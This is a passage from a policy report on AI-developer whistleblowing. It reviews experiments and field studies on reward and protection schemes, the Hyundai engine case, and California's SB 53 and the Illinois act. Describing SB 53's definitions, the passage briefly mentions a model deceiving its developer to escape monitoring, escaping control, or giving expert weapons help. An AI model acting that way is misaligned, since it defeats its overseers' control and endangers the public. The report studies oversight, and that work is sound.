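All these groups had a meeting, a question to answer and the relevant facts fresh in mind. Teams that a company keeps apart may have none of these, so they could be even less likely to combine facts. But employees can look things up and return to a doubt a week later if the company lets them see the records, whereas students who finish an experiment in under an hour cannot.

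Separating evaluators from the training team may also make their meetings less useful. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave three-person groups a murder case to solve. Groups of strangers were the most likely to find the culprit when everyone had the same clues. When some clues were given to only one member, groups in which at least two people already knew each other did better. Strangers tended to combine their opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information. An evaluator who first meets the training team at a release meeting may therefore be less useful there than one who already knows them, even if the company has cleared her to discuss everything.

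### Paying people who already know

Economists study what people do once they have found wrongdoing, and leave out how they find it. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, assigned 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to either small firms or a "public" of six people per session. Each firm had a manager and two employees. To build some loyalty, the three first worked together on puzzles, such as guessing whether Klee or Kandinsky had painted a picture.

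The manager could then double the firm's shared fund by solving hard multiplication problems or by "breaking the law", which took $1 from each member of the public. The employees shared in the gains either way. Before learning what the manager had done, each employee had to say whether they would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and the public got nothing back.

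Butler and colleagues varied three conditions. In some sessions, an employee who reported received $5, which turned the loss into a gain of $2.50. In some sessions, members of the public could send the reporter a smiling or frowning face. In some sessions, members of the public knew that the manager's conduct had cost them money, while in others they knew only that the manager had broken a rule. The table shows the share of employees who were willing to report.

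| Did the public know of the harm? | Could it judge the reporter? | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

Rewards raised the willingness to report by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four rows. They worked in both of the first two rows, which resemble a skipped safety test because outsiders would not know that they had run a greater risk. The possibility of public judgement seemed to discourage reporting, by about 16 points once Butler and colleagues adjusted for other factors, presumably because employees expected that people who saw no victim would see them only as disloyal. This is a reason to keep an AI whistleblower's identity confidential when the harm is hard to explain.

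The third row is odd because the same reward appeared to have no effect. Five of 22 employees reported without a reward and five of 24 with one, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 26 percentage points to a rise of about 22. The difference from the effect in the first row is still statistically significant. Butler and colleagues did not design the experiment to explain this difference and offer only guesses. One is that payment displaced a moral motive that was stronger when the victims knew they were victims.

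Employees were also less willing to report when more of their earnings from the puzzles came from their teammates' work. AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, which could make them feel much more indebted to their colleagues than people in the experiment did. The experiment is less informative about deterrence. Only 8% of the 103 managers broke the law. Fewer seemed to do so when employees could earn a reward, but the difference was not statistically significant.

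A student who gives up $2.50 risks far less than an engineer who might lose her career, and a student who states in advance what she would do is not facing a manager. Butler and colleagues address the second limitation by citing a review of dozens of experiments, which found that treatment effects observed when people were asked in advance also appeared when they faced the real decision. That supports the direction of the effect, but experiments with such small stakes cannot show how large a reward would persuade a real employee to report.

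Schmolke and Utikal (2016) compared the effects of rewards for reporting, fines for staying silent and a plain instruction to report. In their laboratory game, one player could enrich himself in a way that left the others more unequal. Another player who knew could report him to an authority, which would punish him and restore the original payments. All three policies, even the instruction, increased the number of reports, and fines had the strongest effect. Players hurt by the misconduct reported more often than those who gained from it or were unaffected.

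Fines worked in the laboratory because the authority knew who had seen the misconduct. At an AI developer, a regulator would have to prove that the silent employee knew both version numbers and understood the conflict. An employee who could be fined for staying silent about what she knows also has a reason to avoid finding out. She might stop asking the training team what it did after her tests. The plain instruction is more promising because it is cheap and involves no fine.

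Other experiments have offered rewards to people who took part in the wrongdoing themselves. In a 2012 experiment by Bigoni and others, described by Butler and colleagues, rewarding the first member of a price-fixing cartel to report it produced many reports and strongly deterred cartels. In Abbink and Wu's 2017 bribery experiment, amnesty and rewards also deterred illegal deals between strangers, but much less so when the same firm and official dealt with each other repeatedly. Colleagues at an AI developer are closer to those repeat partners, because they expect to keep working together, perhaps even at their next company, since the field is small.

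### Protection and false reports

Participants who have seen the wrongdoing cannot report it by mistake, but they can lie if the experiment allows it. In the experiment in *Whistleblower Protection: Theory and Experimental Evidence* (2020), by Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider, employers could break the rules, employees could report them truthfully or falsely, and prosecutors had to decide whether to investigate. Critics of whistleblower laws had warned that workers who performed badly would make up accusations to protect themselves from dismissal.

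The critics were partly right. When employees could get protection just by claiming to believe that their employer had broken the rules, they made more true reports and more false ones. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate any report, which weakened deterrence. Requiring employees to support the claim with facts reduced these problems.

An example with invented numbers shows how enforcement can fall even when the number of true reports rises. Under the strict rule, a prosecutor receives 20 true reports and five false ones, so 80% are true. Under the lenient rule, she receives 30 true reports and 30 false ones, so half are true. She cannot tell true reports from false ones, and an investigation is worthwhile only if a report has at least a 60% chance of being true. She therefore investigates all 25 reports under the strict rule and none of the 60 under the lenient one.

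This experiment could not measure one drawback of the strict rule, because the employees in it knew what their employers had done. An evaluator who suspects a mismatched checkpoint has only half the evidence, so a rule that protects only employees who have all of it would not protect her. Weak reports are less of a problem for a regulator that can easily check the company's records. If looking up two version numbers takes an afternoon, even a 10% chance that a report is true may justify the effort.

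### Whether payment weakens moral motives

Opponents of rewards often argue that money displaces moral motives, an effect economists call crowding out. Someone who would have reported out of conscience may refuse to do it for pay, or may worry that others will think she did it for the money. If enough people react that way, a reward reduces the number of reports.

There is little laboratory evidence for the displacement argument. Besides reporting the odd result in their third row, Butler and colleagues tested whether a reward weakens the effect of public approval and found no sign that it does. When the public knew of the harm, approval increased reporting only if there was also a reward, the opposite of what the argument predicts. They also cite a 2013 experiment by Breuer on tax evasion, in which rewards strongly increased reporting with little displacement.

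The clearest case of displacement comes from a real workplace. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report in confidence whether their colleagues had come to work. He randomly chose who would be paid for reporting an absence. He also told some employees about the penalties their colleagues might face, and guaranteed others that the government would not see the reports. Payment lowered the share of employees who reported an absence from 15% to 10% among those told about the penalties, but raised it from 6% to 12% among those given the guarantee.

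The employees were evidently willing to take money for information, but some would not take it for getting a colleague punished. This helps explain why the experiments had different results. In Santa Barbara the target was a fellow student randomly assigned to be the manager for one stage of a game, while in Afghanistan it was a real colleague who might face a penalty. A report about an AI developer could resemble either. An engineer who reports that the company released an untested checkpoint may see the company as the target, unless she knows that a friend forgot to tell the evaluators.

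The effect of a reward may also depend on how serious the misconduct seems. *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), by the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, compared rewards, protection, duties to report and fines for not reporting in survey experiments with more than 2,000 employees. Respondents read about misconduct at work and stated how likely they would be to report it. Money mattered most when the misconduct seemed minor to them. When it seemed seriously wrong, a duty to report could be enough, and in some cases a reward lowered the stated willingness to report. Respondents were predicting their own behavior without facing a boss or receiving a reward. Few people like to describe themselves as greedy, so the survey may exaggerate how much rewards discourage reporting.

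If the pattern is real, it supports offering rewards for reporting violations that seem merely procedural. Few employees would worry much about five weeks of extra training, so a payment might persuade one of them to report it. A tester who has watched a model give real help with a biological weapon is more likely to need protection and someone who will listen than a payment.

Some rewards may also avoid the appearance of buying people's reports. Kelly, Lennard and Tian compared cash with prosocial rewards, which benefit a good cause instead of the reporter, in internal reporting programmes. Prosocial rewards made people more likely to report than no reward did, and motivated them no less than cash. The researchers found weak evidence that prosocial rewards worked by making reporting seem more moral. A donation would not replace lost shares, so these rewards suit an early internal warning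 better than a report that could end a career.

Experience with large rewards also gives some reassurance. Beri and Baker cite a 2010 study by Kesselheim and others of people who had reported drug companies under a US law that pays whistleblowers a share of the money recovered. These people said their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. They may have flattered themselves, and the study could not include anyone whom the prospect of payment had deterred from reporting. Still, a large reward had not stopped people who described their motives this way from coming forward.

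### What happens before the decision

Participants in the reward experiments did not have to find the wrongdoing themselves. Butler and colleagues asked employees what they would do if they found out that the manager had broken the law, and Feldman and Lobel described the misconduct to participants. Fiorin's employees came closest to ordinary witnesses because they had to know who was absent, but absence is easy to recognise. These experiments therefore measure r in the detection formula, the chance that a person reports a violation she has recognised, without testing whether she would recognise it.

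That makes their headline effects a poor guide to how many more violations a reward would expose. Suppose only 10% of the relevant employees at an AI developer notice a mismatched checkpoint, and a reward raises their willingness to report from 19% to 59%, as in the first row of the Santa Barbara table. The share of all these employees who report then rises from about 2% to 6%. If the company instead opened its release records and 60% noticed, 11% would report without any reward. With both measures, 35% would report.

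The calculation assumes that a reward does not make people look for violations, but it might. An experiment could measure how much by combining the two traditions. Participants would work in small groups on ordinary tasks. In some groups, one person's records would contain a version number that conflicted with the one in another person's records, and in the rest nothing would be wrong. Nobody would tell participants about the conflict. The experimenters would offer a reward to half the groups, and would let half of the rewarded groups and half of the unrewarded groups open their colleagues' records. A private questionnaire at the end would show who had noticed the conflict and kept quiet, which neither company records nor surveys of whistleblowers can reveal.

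## Field data on who uncovers wrongdoing and what rewards change

In laboratory experiments, participants who report a manager give up a few dollars. Field studies cover people who risked their careers by reporting, and a few who collected millions, but researchers cannot control who knew what. Nearly all of the field studies are about fraud.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010, studied lawsuits that shareholders had filed against large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Removing weak cases left 216 alleged frauds, "alleged" because the companies settled before a verdict. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first helped bring the fraud to light. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the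 executive whom the press celebrated for warning the company's chairman, because the newspaper's reporting had already begun to force the scandal into the open.

In 64 of the cases, the company's own managers or board revealed the fraud. The table covers the other 152. Short sellers are investors who profit when a share price falls.

| Who brought the fraud to light | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
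| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% |
| News media | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% |

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, but still only about one in six. Dyck and colleagues think that hardly any fraud can happen without several employees knowing, so many people must have kept quiet. Employees' true share may be somewhat higher, since some frauds credited to journalists may have come from an employee's secret tip. Analysts and short sellers could expose as many as they did because public companies must publish accounts, which outsiders can search for oddities. Outsiders have nothing comparable to search when an AI developer doesn't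 publish its safety tests.

In 82% of the cases where the employee who reported wrongdoing is named, that employee said they were fired, resigned under pressure or lost responsibilities. One of these employees, the engineer George Galatis, reported the refuelling practice at the Millstone nuclear plant and later said that he would not do it again.

Auditors also had reason to hesitate. Eight of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors at companies where another outsider exposed it. An outside evaluator whom an AI developer hires and can replace is in a similar position.

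Employees play a larger part in exposing smaller frauds. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases collected from the association's members, with a median loss of $104,000. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees sent 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds.

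The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted 8 months and those by owners or executives 23, which may mean that senior people can hide more or that fewer colleagues dare to report them. Organisations with a hotline or another formal channel found frauds after 11 months, compared with 17 months elsewhere, though this may be because well-run organisations are more likely to have both a hotline and good auditors.

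ACFE's members chose which cases to submit, and most of the cases involve theft from the employer. An employee who reports a thieving colleague helps the company. When an AI developer breaks a safety promise, the company itself is the wrongdoer, so its managers have less reason to welcome the report.

### Frauds that stay hidden

Counts of exposed frauds leave out frauds that were never caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many there are by using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron and about a fifth of large US public companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched these companies for similar frauds.

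Dyck and colleagues assume that Andersen's clients had been as likely to commit fraud as other companies. If so, normal scrutiny would have missed any extra frauds found among them. For example, if old frauds emerge at 2% of other companies and at 6% of Andersen's former clients, normal scrutiny catches at most a third of frauds, and less if some escaped even the extra attention those clients received.

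Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is that one third of frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. They infer that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The detected share varies with the measure, from 29% for frauds that auditors exposed to 52% for cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounts. A 2014 draft of the paper put the share at a quarter.

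The main threat to the estimate is that Andersen's clients may have differed from other companies, though it is somewhat reassuring that earlier research found no difference in the quality of Andersen's audits. Heavy suspicion may also have led people to accuse companies that had made honest mistakes, which would make normal scrutiny look less effective than it was.

"Detected" here means that the public found out. The undetected two thirds include frauds that employees knew about and kept to themselves, and frauds that no honest employee had noticed. A reward could lead employees to report some of the frauds they knew about, but the study cannot show how many of those there were.

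### What False Claims Act rewards change

The oldest large reward programme in the United States is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union Army. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money owes three times the damage plus a penalty for each claim. Under the act's qui tam procedure, a private person can sue on the government's behalf. She files the suit in secret so that the Department of Justice can investigate without alerting the company and decide whether to join. She normally receives 15 to 25% of the money recovered if the department joins, and 25 to 30% if she wins without it.

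Because only the first person to file can collect the reward, an employee who knows half the facts has a reason not to discuss them with the colleague who knows the rest.

The government pays for much of American health care, so people who report fraud in that industry often qualify for a reward. People who reported other frauds on shareholders between 1996 and 2004 mostly did not. Dyck and colleagues used this difference to study the effect of rewards, and found that employees exposed 7 of the 17 health care frauds (41%) and 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14%).

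The gap is statistically significant but imprecise, and could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 51 percentage points. If two of the seven cases belonged in another category, the gap would no longer be significant. Four of the seven involved a qui tam suit, and only three people brought those suits, because one man exposed frauds at two companies. If someone other than an employee had exposed these four frauds, the health care figure would be 3 in 17, or 18%, close to the figure elsewhere. That supports the idea that money made the difference, but it also means the result depends on three people's decisions.

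Health care may differ from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards. Dyck and colleagues controlled for two such differences, how heavily the government regulates an industry and how many layers of management its companies have, and the gap remained. They also found that in industries with more layers, employees were less likely to be the ones who exposed a fraud. Employees in such companies may see less of what executives do, as the theory of structural secrecy predicts, but they may also be more afraid to report it.

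Legal protection alone seems to have done little. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of public companies more protection against dismissal, their share of detections fell from 18% to 13%. With only five employee cases in the later period, the fall could easily be due to chance.

A stronger test compares the same courts before and after a change in the rewards. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits from 1994 to 2012. In that period, three appeals court decisions made suing more lucrative in some parts of the country, for instance by raising the damages or penalties. Whistleblowers did not control when the decisions came, and courts elsewhere did not have to follow them, so those courts could serve as a comparison.

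Suits rose by 6.9% in the affected courts. The share that the Department of Justice joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%, so the additional suits were apparently no weaker than usual. The department also spent 36.5% longer investigating. Dey and colleagues take the longer investigations as a sign of better information, but having more suits and the same number of lawyers would also slow the department down.

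Whistleblowers can often choose where to sue, since a national company does business in many districts, and this could inflate the result. Suppose two groups of courts would each receive 100 suits. If a favourable decision leads three whistleblowers to file in the first group instead of the second, the first receives 103 suits and the second 97, a difference of about 6% with no additional reports.

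The estimate also measures the effect of a modest change to existing rewards. In the earlier example with 12 informed employees, making each person 6.9% more likely to report would raise the chance of a report only from 46% to 48%. The health care comparison suggests an effect closer to the tripling of each person's likelihood in that example, which raised the chance of a report to 86%. The evidence from fraud is consistent with either effect.

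Critics fear that rewards draw reports away from companies' own channels. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had complained internally before they sued, but they could not count complaints that never became lawsuits. They would therefore have missed an employee who stopped helping her employer fix problems and never sued.

### Whether the money covers the cost

Dey and colleagues also traced what happened to up to 1,168 whistleblowers. In their lawsuits, more than a third reported being fired, and 21% reported no retaliation. Most said the company had ignored their warning, and 6% said it had opened an investigation. The researchers found career histories for 89 of them on a professional networking site. On average, these people had a new job within about a year, and 52% of the new jobs were at least as good as the old ones.

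In the long run, whistleblowers' incomes were about 8.6%, or $6,500 a year, lower than those of similar colleagues. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of that loss. These figures are much more encouraging than those of Dyck and colleagues, whose sample consisted of only 17 named employees, all at large companies.

But the income figure is the median for a person's neighbourhood, so a whistleblower who lost her job but stayed in her house would appear to have lost nothing. The expected reward is also an average, and most suits did not settle. For an AI engineer with $400,000 of shares at stake, as in the earlier example, $140,000 would cover about a third of the possible loss.

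The programme's future is in some doubt. *Major Whistleblower Decisions of 2026* (2026), a survey by an American law firm, reports record recoveries and filings but also renewed legal challenges to the programme. Defendants argue that the Constitution does not allow private people to enforce the law for the government, and a federal judge in Florida agreed with them in 2024.

### Whether rewards prevent wrongdoing

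A reward programme could also prevent violations, because managers who expect to be reported may behave better. The economist Jetson Leder-Luis measured this effect for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* He tracked Medicare's spending on the treatments at issue in several large whistleblower suits. In one suit, whistleblowers alleged that hospitals kept patients overnight after a spinal procedure because Medicare paid more for an overnight stay. He compared spending on the treatments at issue with spending on a mix of other treatments, chosen so that both had followed the same path before the suit.

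Spending fell well below the comparison after the suits. Leder-Luis estimated that cases with about $1.9 billion in settlements saved roughly $19 billion over five years. Since he studied large, successful suits, the typical suit probably saves much less. A scandal can also lead Medicare to change its payment rules, and his method cannot easily separate the effect of a new rule from that of a lawsuit. Some of the treatments doctors stopped providing may have been useful.

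The deterrent effect of the SEC's reward programme is harder to measure. The programme began in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that followed the 2008 crisis. Berger and Lee (2022) explain in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* that the law reached all public companies at almost the same time, which left no obvious group for comparison. They found one by using state laws. Some states already paid for reports of fraud at companies whose shares their public pension funds held. Dodd-Frank should have changed the behaviour of these companies less, because whistleblowers could already be paid for reporting them before 2011.

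Berger and Lee measured fraud risk with the F-score, which rises as a company's accounts look more like those of companies that have misstated theirs. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, the scores of companies that the state laws had not covered fell by up to 22% after Dodd-Frank. In an earlier dissertation, Lee studied the state laws, which took effect at different times between 1987 and 2010. She found that exposure to them reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%.

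Pension funds do not choose shares at random, so the companies they held may have differed from the rest in how they reacted to the financial crisis or to other parts of Dodd-Frank. The F-score is also only a sign of fraud, and managers who feared whistleblowers might have become either more honest or better at making false accounts look normal.

Whistleblowers can help a regulator even after it has opened a case. Call, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, conclude that whistleblowers are a valuable source of information for investigators. Cases with a whistleblower ended in larger penalties, though whistleblowers may be more likely to report serious frauds.

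### How the SEC's programme works

Anyone with information about a possible breach of securities law can send the SEC a tip and stay anonymous by using a lawyer. If the information is original and leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10 to 30% of the money it collects, as Berger and Lee describe. The share depends on how useful the information was and whether the whistleblower delayed reporting it or took part in the violation. The awards come from a fund financed by sanctions, so they do not reduce victims' compensation.

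The SEC's whistleblower rules are meant to keep internal reporting attractive. If an employee reports inside the company and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her report as if it had arrived on the date she reported internally. Reporting internally can also increase her award. The SEC reported in 2021 that more than three quarters of the insiders who had received awards had first raised their concern internally or knew that their managers were aware of it.

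The SEC normally does not reward people whose main job is compliance or internal audit for reporting what they learn at work, or directors and officers for reporting violations they hear of through the company's own reporting system. It did not want to pay people for passing on what their employers already pay them to find and correct. It makes exceptions if the report is needed to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, or if the company is obstructing an investigation. A compliance officer can also claim a reward if 120 days have passed since she told the responsible people inside the company. In 2014 the SEC made its first award to such an employee, who received more than $300,000 after the company failed to act.

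This restriction matters when knowledge is split across departments, because compliance staff are often the only people whose job is to gather it. Governance staff at an AI developer do similar work when they compare test records with the safety framework. A programme that copied the SEC's rule could exclude some of the few people able to see a whole violation, or make them wait four months while the company released the model.

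### Tips that lead nowhere

In the year to September 2024, the SEC received about 25,000 tips and paid $255 million to 47 people. Two individuals sent more than 14,000 of the tips. Excluding those, the SEC received more than 200 tips for every person who received an award that year.

This ratio exaggerates how many tips are worthless. Cases take years, so the 2024 awards were for much older tips, submitted when the SEC received fewer. A true tip may also concern a violation too small for an award, or repeat what the SEC already knows. But someone still has to read every tip, and if a first look at each of the remaining 11,000 took three hours, the SEC would need about 18 full-time staff just to sort them.

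An AI regulator would probably receive far fewer reports, since only a few companies build the most powerful models. The nuclear regulator, which also oversees a specialised industry but pays no rewards, received 261 allegations in 2024. Rewards would raise the number, and complaints from members of the public who dislike a chatbot's answers might raise it further.

Research on False Claims Act suits offers mixed evidence on the quality of paid reports. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), an earlier draft of the study by Dey and colleagues, reported that only 30% of cases settled and raised a concern about meritless allegations. The published version concluded that larger rewards do not mainly attract such allegations. Both can be true, because a programme can attract many weak suits at any reward level without the proportion of weak suits rising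 as rewards increase.

Dyck and colleagues also compared the share of weak shareholder lawsuits across industries. They report 36.7% for health care and 57.8% elsewhere, and conclude that rewards do not encourage frivolous suits. But their own counts for health care, 13 weak suits out of 30, give 43%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. These suits are also a poor measure of whether employees make false allegations, because shareholders' lawyers usually file them after a share price falls.

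### An engineer at Hyundai

The closest case to AI safety comes from the car industry. In 2015, after the General Motors ignition scandal, Congress created a reward programme for employees and contractors of car makers, parts suppliers and dealers. The safety regulator, NHTSA, can pay them 10 to 30% of the sanctions it collects if their information about a serious defect, or a failure to report one, leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. If the company has an internal channel that protects them from retaliation, they normally have to use it first, unless they have good reason to expect reprisals or the company already knows about the problem.

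Kim Gwang-ho had worked as an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea for about 25 years. In August 2016 he flew to Washington and told NHTSA that the company was not doing enough about engines that could seize while the car was moving and sometimes caught fire. Hyundai had recalled about 470,000 cars in the United States the year before and blamed debris left over from manufacturing, but Kim believed the problem was wider.

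He worked on Hyundai's quality strategy team, where he could see internal reports on defects and how the company was handling them. Reuters reported that he gave the authorities about 250 pages of documents, including a report from his own team. The recall notices were public, so he could compare what Hyundai had told the regulator with what its engineers had written. His job gave him enough information to do this without having designed the engine or knowing everything other departments knew.

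Hyundai dismissed Kim that November and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In 2020 the American arms of Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties of $210 million, after NHTSA found they had been too slow to recall 1.6 million vehicles. In November 2021 NHTSA paid Kim more than $24 million, its first award. This was the maximum 30%, calculated only on the $81 million the companies had paid in cash. The rest of the penalty was required spending on safety and sums they would owe only if they broke the agreement.

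The case shows that a large reward can follow a safety report, but not that the prospect of a reward prompted it, since NHTSA had not yet written detailed rules for the programme when Kim came forward. He waited five years for the money, and an AI developer may replace its models several times in that period.

A similar employee at an AI developer would see the evaluation results and also read what the company tells regulators. If the company gave those tasks to different people, an engineer as determined as Kim might have only one of the two kinds of evidence Kim had.

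### The British case against rewards

British financial regulators rejected the American approach of paying whistleblowers. After a parliamentary commission on banking standards asked for research, officials from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority visited agencies in the United States. They reported their conclusion to Parliament's Treasury Committee in a July 2014 note, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*.

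The regulators had seen no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They argued that rewards would help only the few people whose information led to a fine and would leave everyone else without protection. A programme would also be expensive to run and could undermine companies' own reporting channels. The regulators worried about malicious reports and about employees who might encourage a violation, or let it grow, to earn a larger payment. Defence lawyers could challenge a paid witness's credibility in court. The regulators chose to strengthen internal channels instead, and from 2016 they required large banks and insurers to put a senior person in charge of them.

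The claim about evidence was too strong even then, because the health care comparison had been published four years earlier, though it was only one study with few cases. The results of Dey and colleagues later weakened that claim further, along with the fear that rewards would draw people away from internal channels. The objection that people would let violations grow is stronger, because a percentage reward pays more for a larger fraud and neither study measured whether larger rewards led people to wait.

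Rewards help only a few people, which is a reason to offer protection against retaliation as well. The SEC and NHTSA programmes offer both.

British policy on rewards was never uniform, and it has since moved towards them. The competition authority has paid for information about cartels since 2008, and in 2023 it raised the maximum reward from £100,000 to £250,000. The head of the Serious Fraud Office called for payments to whistleblowers in 2024. In November 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), opened a scheme much like the American ones. If a report about serious tax avoidance or evasion brings in at least £1.5 million, the scheme offers the whistleblower 15 to 30% of the additional tax collected. HMRC's earlier discretionary payments totalled less than £1 million a year. Large tax disputes take years, so the scheme's effect will be slow to appear.

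### Money leaves records

People who steal money usually try to hide the loss. In ACFE's cases, 39% of the culprits created false paper documents and 33% altered real ones, while only 11% made no attempt at concealment. A forged invoice can deceive an accountant, but it is also evidence and may contradict a bank's or supplier's records. Outsiders notice when they lose money, which may be why customers sent 21% of the tips and vendors 11%.

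An AI evaluator can skip a test without forging anything, and no supplier or customer has a record that would expose the omission, as one might in a fraud case. If the model never causes visible harm, nobody may ever have a reason to ask about the test. Internal hotline records also come largely from fraud and workplace disputes, so they have the same weakness as a guide to skipped tests.

Field studies of fraud also depend on a measure of its size. Courts can calculate how much a hospital overcharged, and a whistleblower can estimate her share before she decides to sue. When frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample came to light, the companies' share prices fell by about 20% within two days. News that an AI developer had tested the wrong checkpoint might not move its share price at all, and the damage would be hard to calculate if the model had so far done no harm.

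Old violations may also be harder to find at AI developers than in financial accounts. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, new auditors could re-examine the accounts it had audited, but an AI developer may no longer have the model checkpoint involved in a violation.

Some safety violations leave records like those of fraud. Hyundai's engineers wrote reports on defects, which American law required the company to disclose to NHTSA by a deadline. Once somebody produced the reports, the missing notification became evidence. Similarly, if an AI developer must file a dated result for every required test, an employee can point to a missing result as evidence that it skipped one. Without that duty, a missing result doesn't prove a violation.

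## What laws and company policies ask an employee to know

Hyundai's engineer could show that the company had broken a rule because American law required car makers to report defects by a deadline. An employee of an AI developer needs a similar rule to cite and a law that protects her job if she reports a violation. Such laws differ in whom they protect and what that person must believe. Most protect an employee whose report turns out to be wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. None gives an employee the right to open another team's records.

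### California's two laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It also protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harmful theft of a model's weights, a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

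A covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above her or another covered employee with the power to investigate. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic under the act only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A model that helped someone plan a bombing with ordinary explosives would not meet this definition, regardless of how many people the bombing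 might kill.

Employees may not know whether SB 53 covers them, and the courts may have to decide. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks.

Employees whom SB 53 does not cover still have the protections of section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, as SB 53 confirms. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency, or to someone in the company with the authority to act on it, if she has reasonable cause to believe that the violation occurred. SB 53 also makes it unlawful for a large developer to violate its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An employee who reports that her company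 broke its framework is therefore reporting a violation of law, which might not have been the case before SB 53.

This works only if SB 53 applies to her employer. The act covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must have a framework. In January 2026 LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known developers above the computing threshold, and OpenAI as the only one that also met the revenue test. Others have probably joined them since. But computing totals are often secret, so an engineer could know that her company broke its framework without knowing whether the law required the company to follow it.

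Employees may also struggle to tell whether an incident went unreported. A developer must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from public records requests. An engineer who saw an incident needs reasonable cause to believe that the company did not report it, but she normally has no way to check. LawAI suggests that companies now have a reason to tell staff when they have filed a report, because staff might otherwise go to the Attorney General unnecessarily.

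SB 53 requires the least certainty from employees who report inside the company. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns, and a good-faith belief is enough to use it, so an employee who has only some of the facts can report. The developer must send that employee a monthly update on the investigation and share reports with officers and directors each quarter, leaving out anyone accused in the report. However, the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. LawAI points out that if the company identified and punished an employee whose good-faith report fell short of that standard, she would have no claim under the ban. The act does not forbid companies to look for the sender, who is easier to find when few people can use the channel.

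According to the Institute for Law & AI, an earlier draft of the bill also protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, although it set the threshold for deaths and injuries at 100 people. The final act leaves contractors out, even though developers often hire them to test models. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that legislators also cut the fine for "catastrophic" incidents from $10 million to $1 million and removed any mention of outside audits.

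### Illinois and New York

Illinois and Connecticut have since passed their own laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, copies most of California's whistleblower chapter almost word for word, including the definition of a covered employee. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of places where employees can report, and it raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the National Law Review notes that many of its duties begin a year later. One of these is the duty to follow a framework, so an employee who reports in 2027 that a company broke its framework may not be able to point to a breach of the Illinois act.

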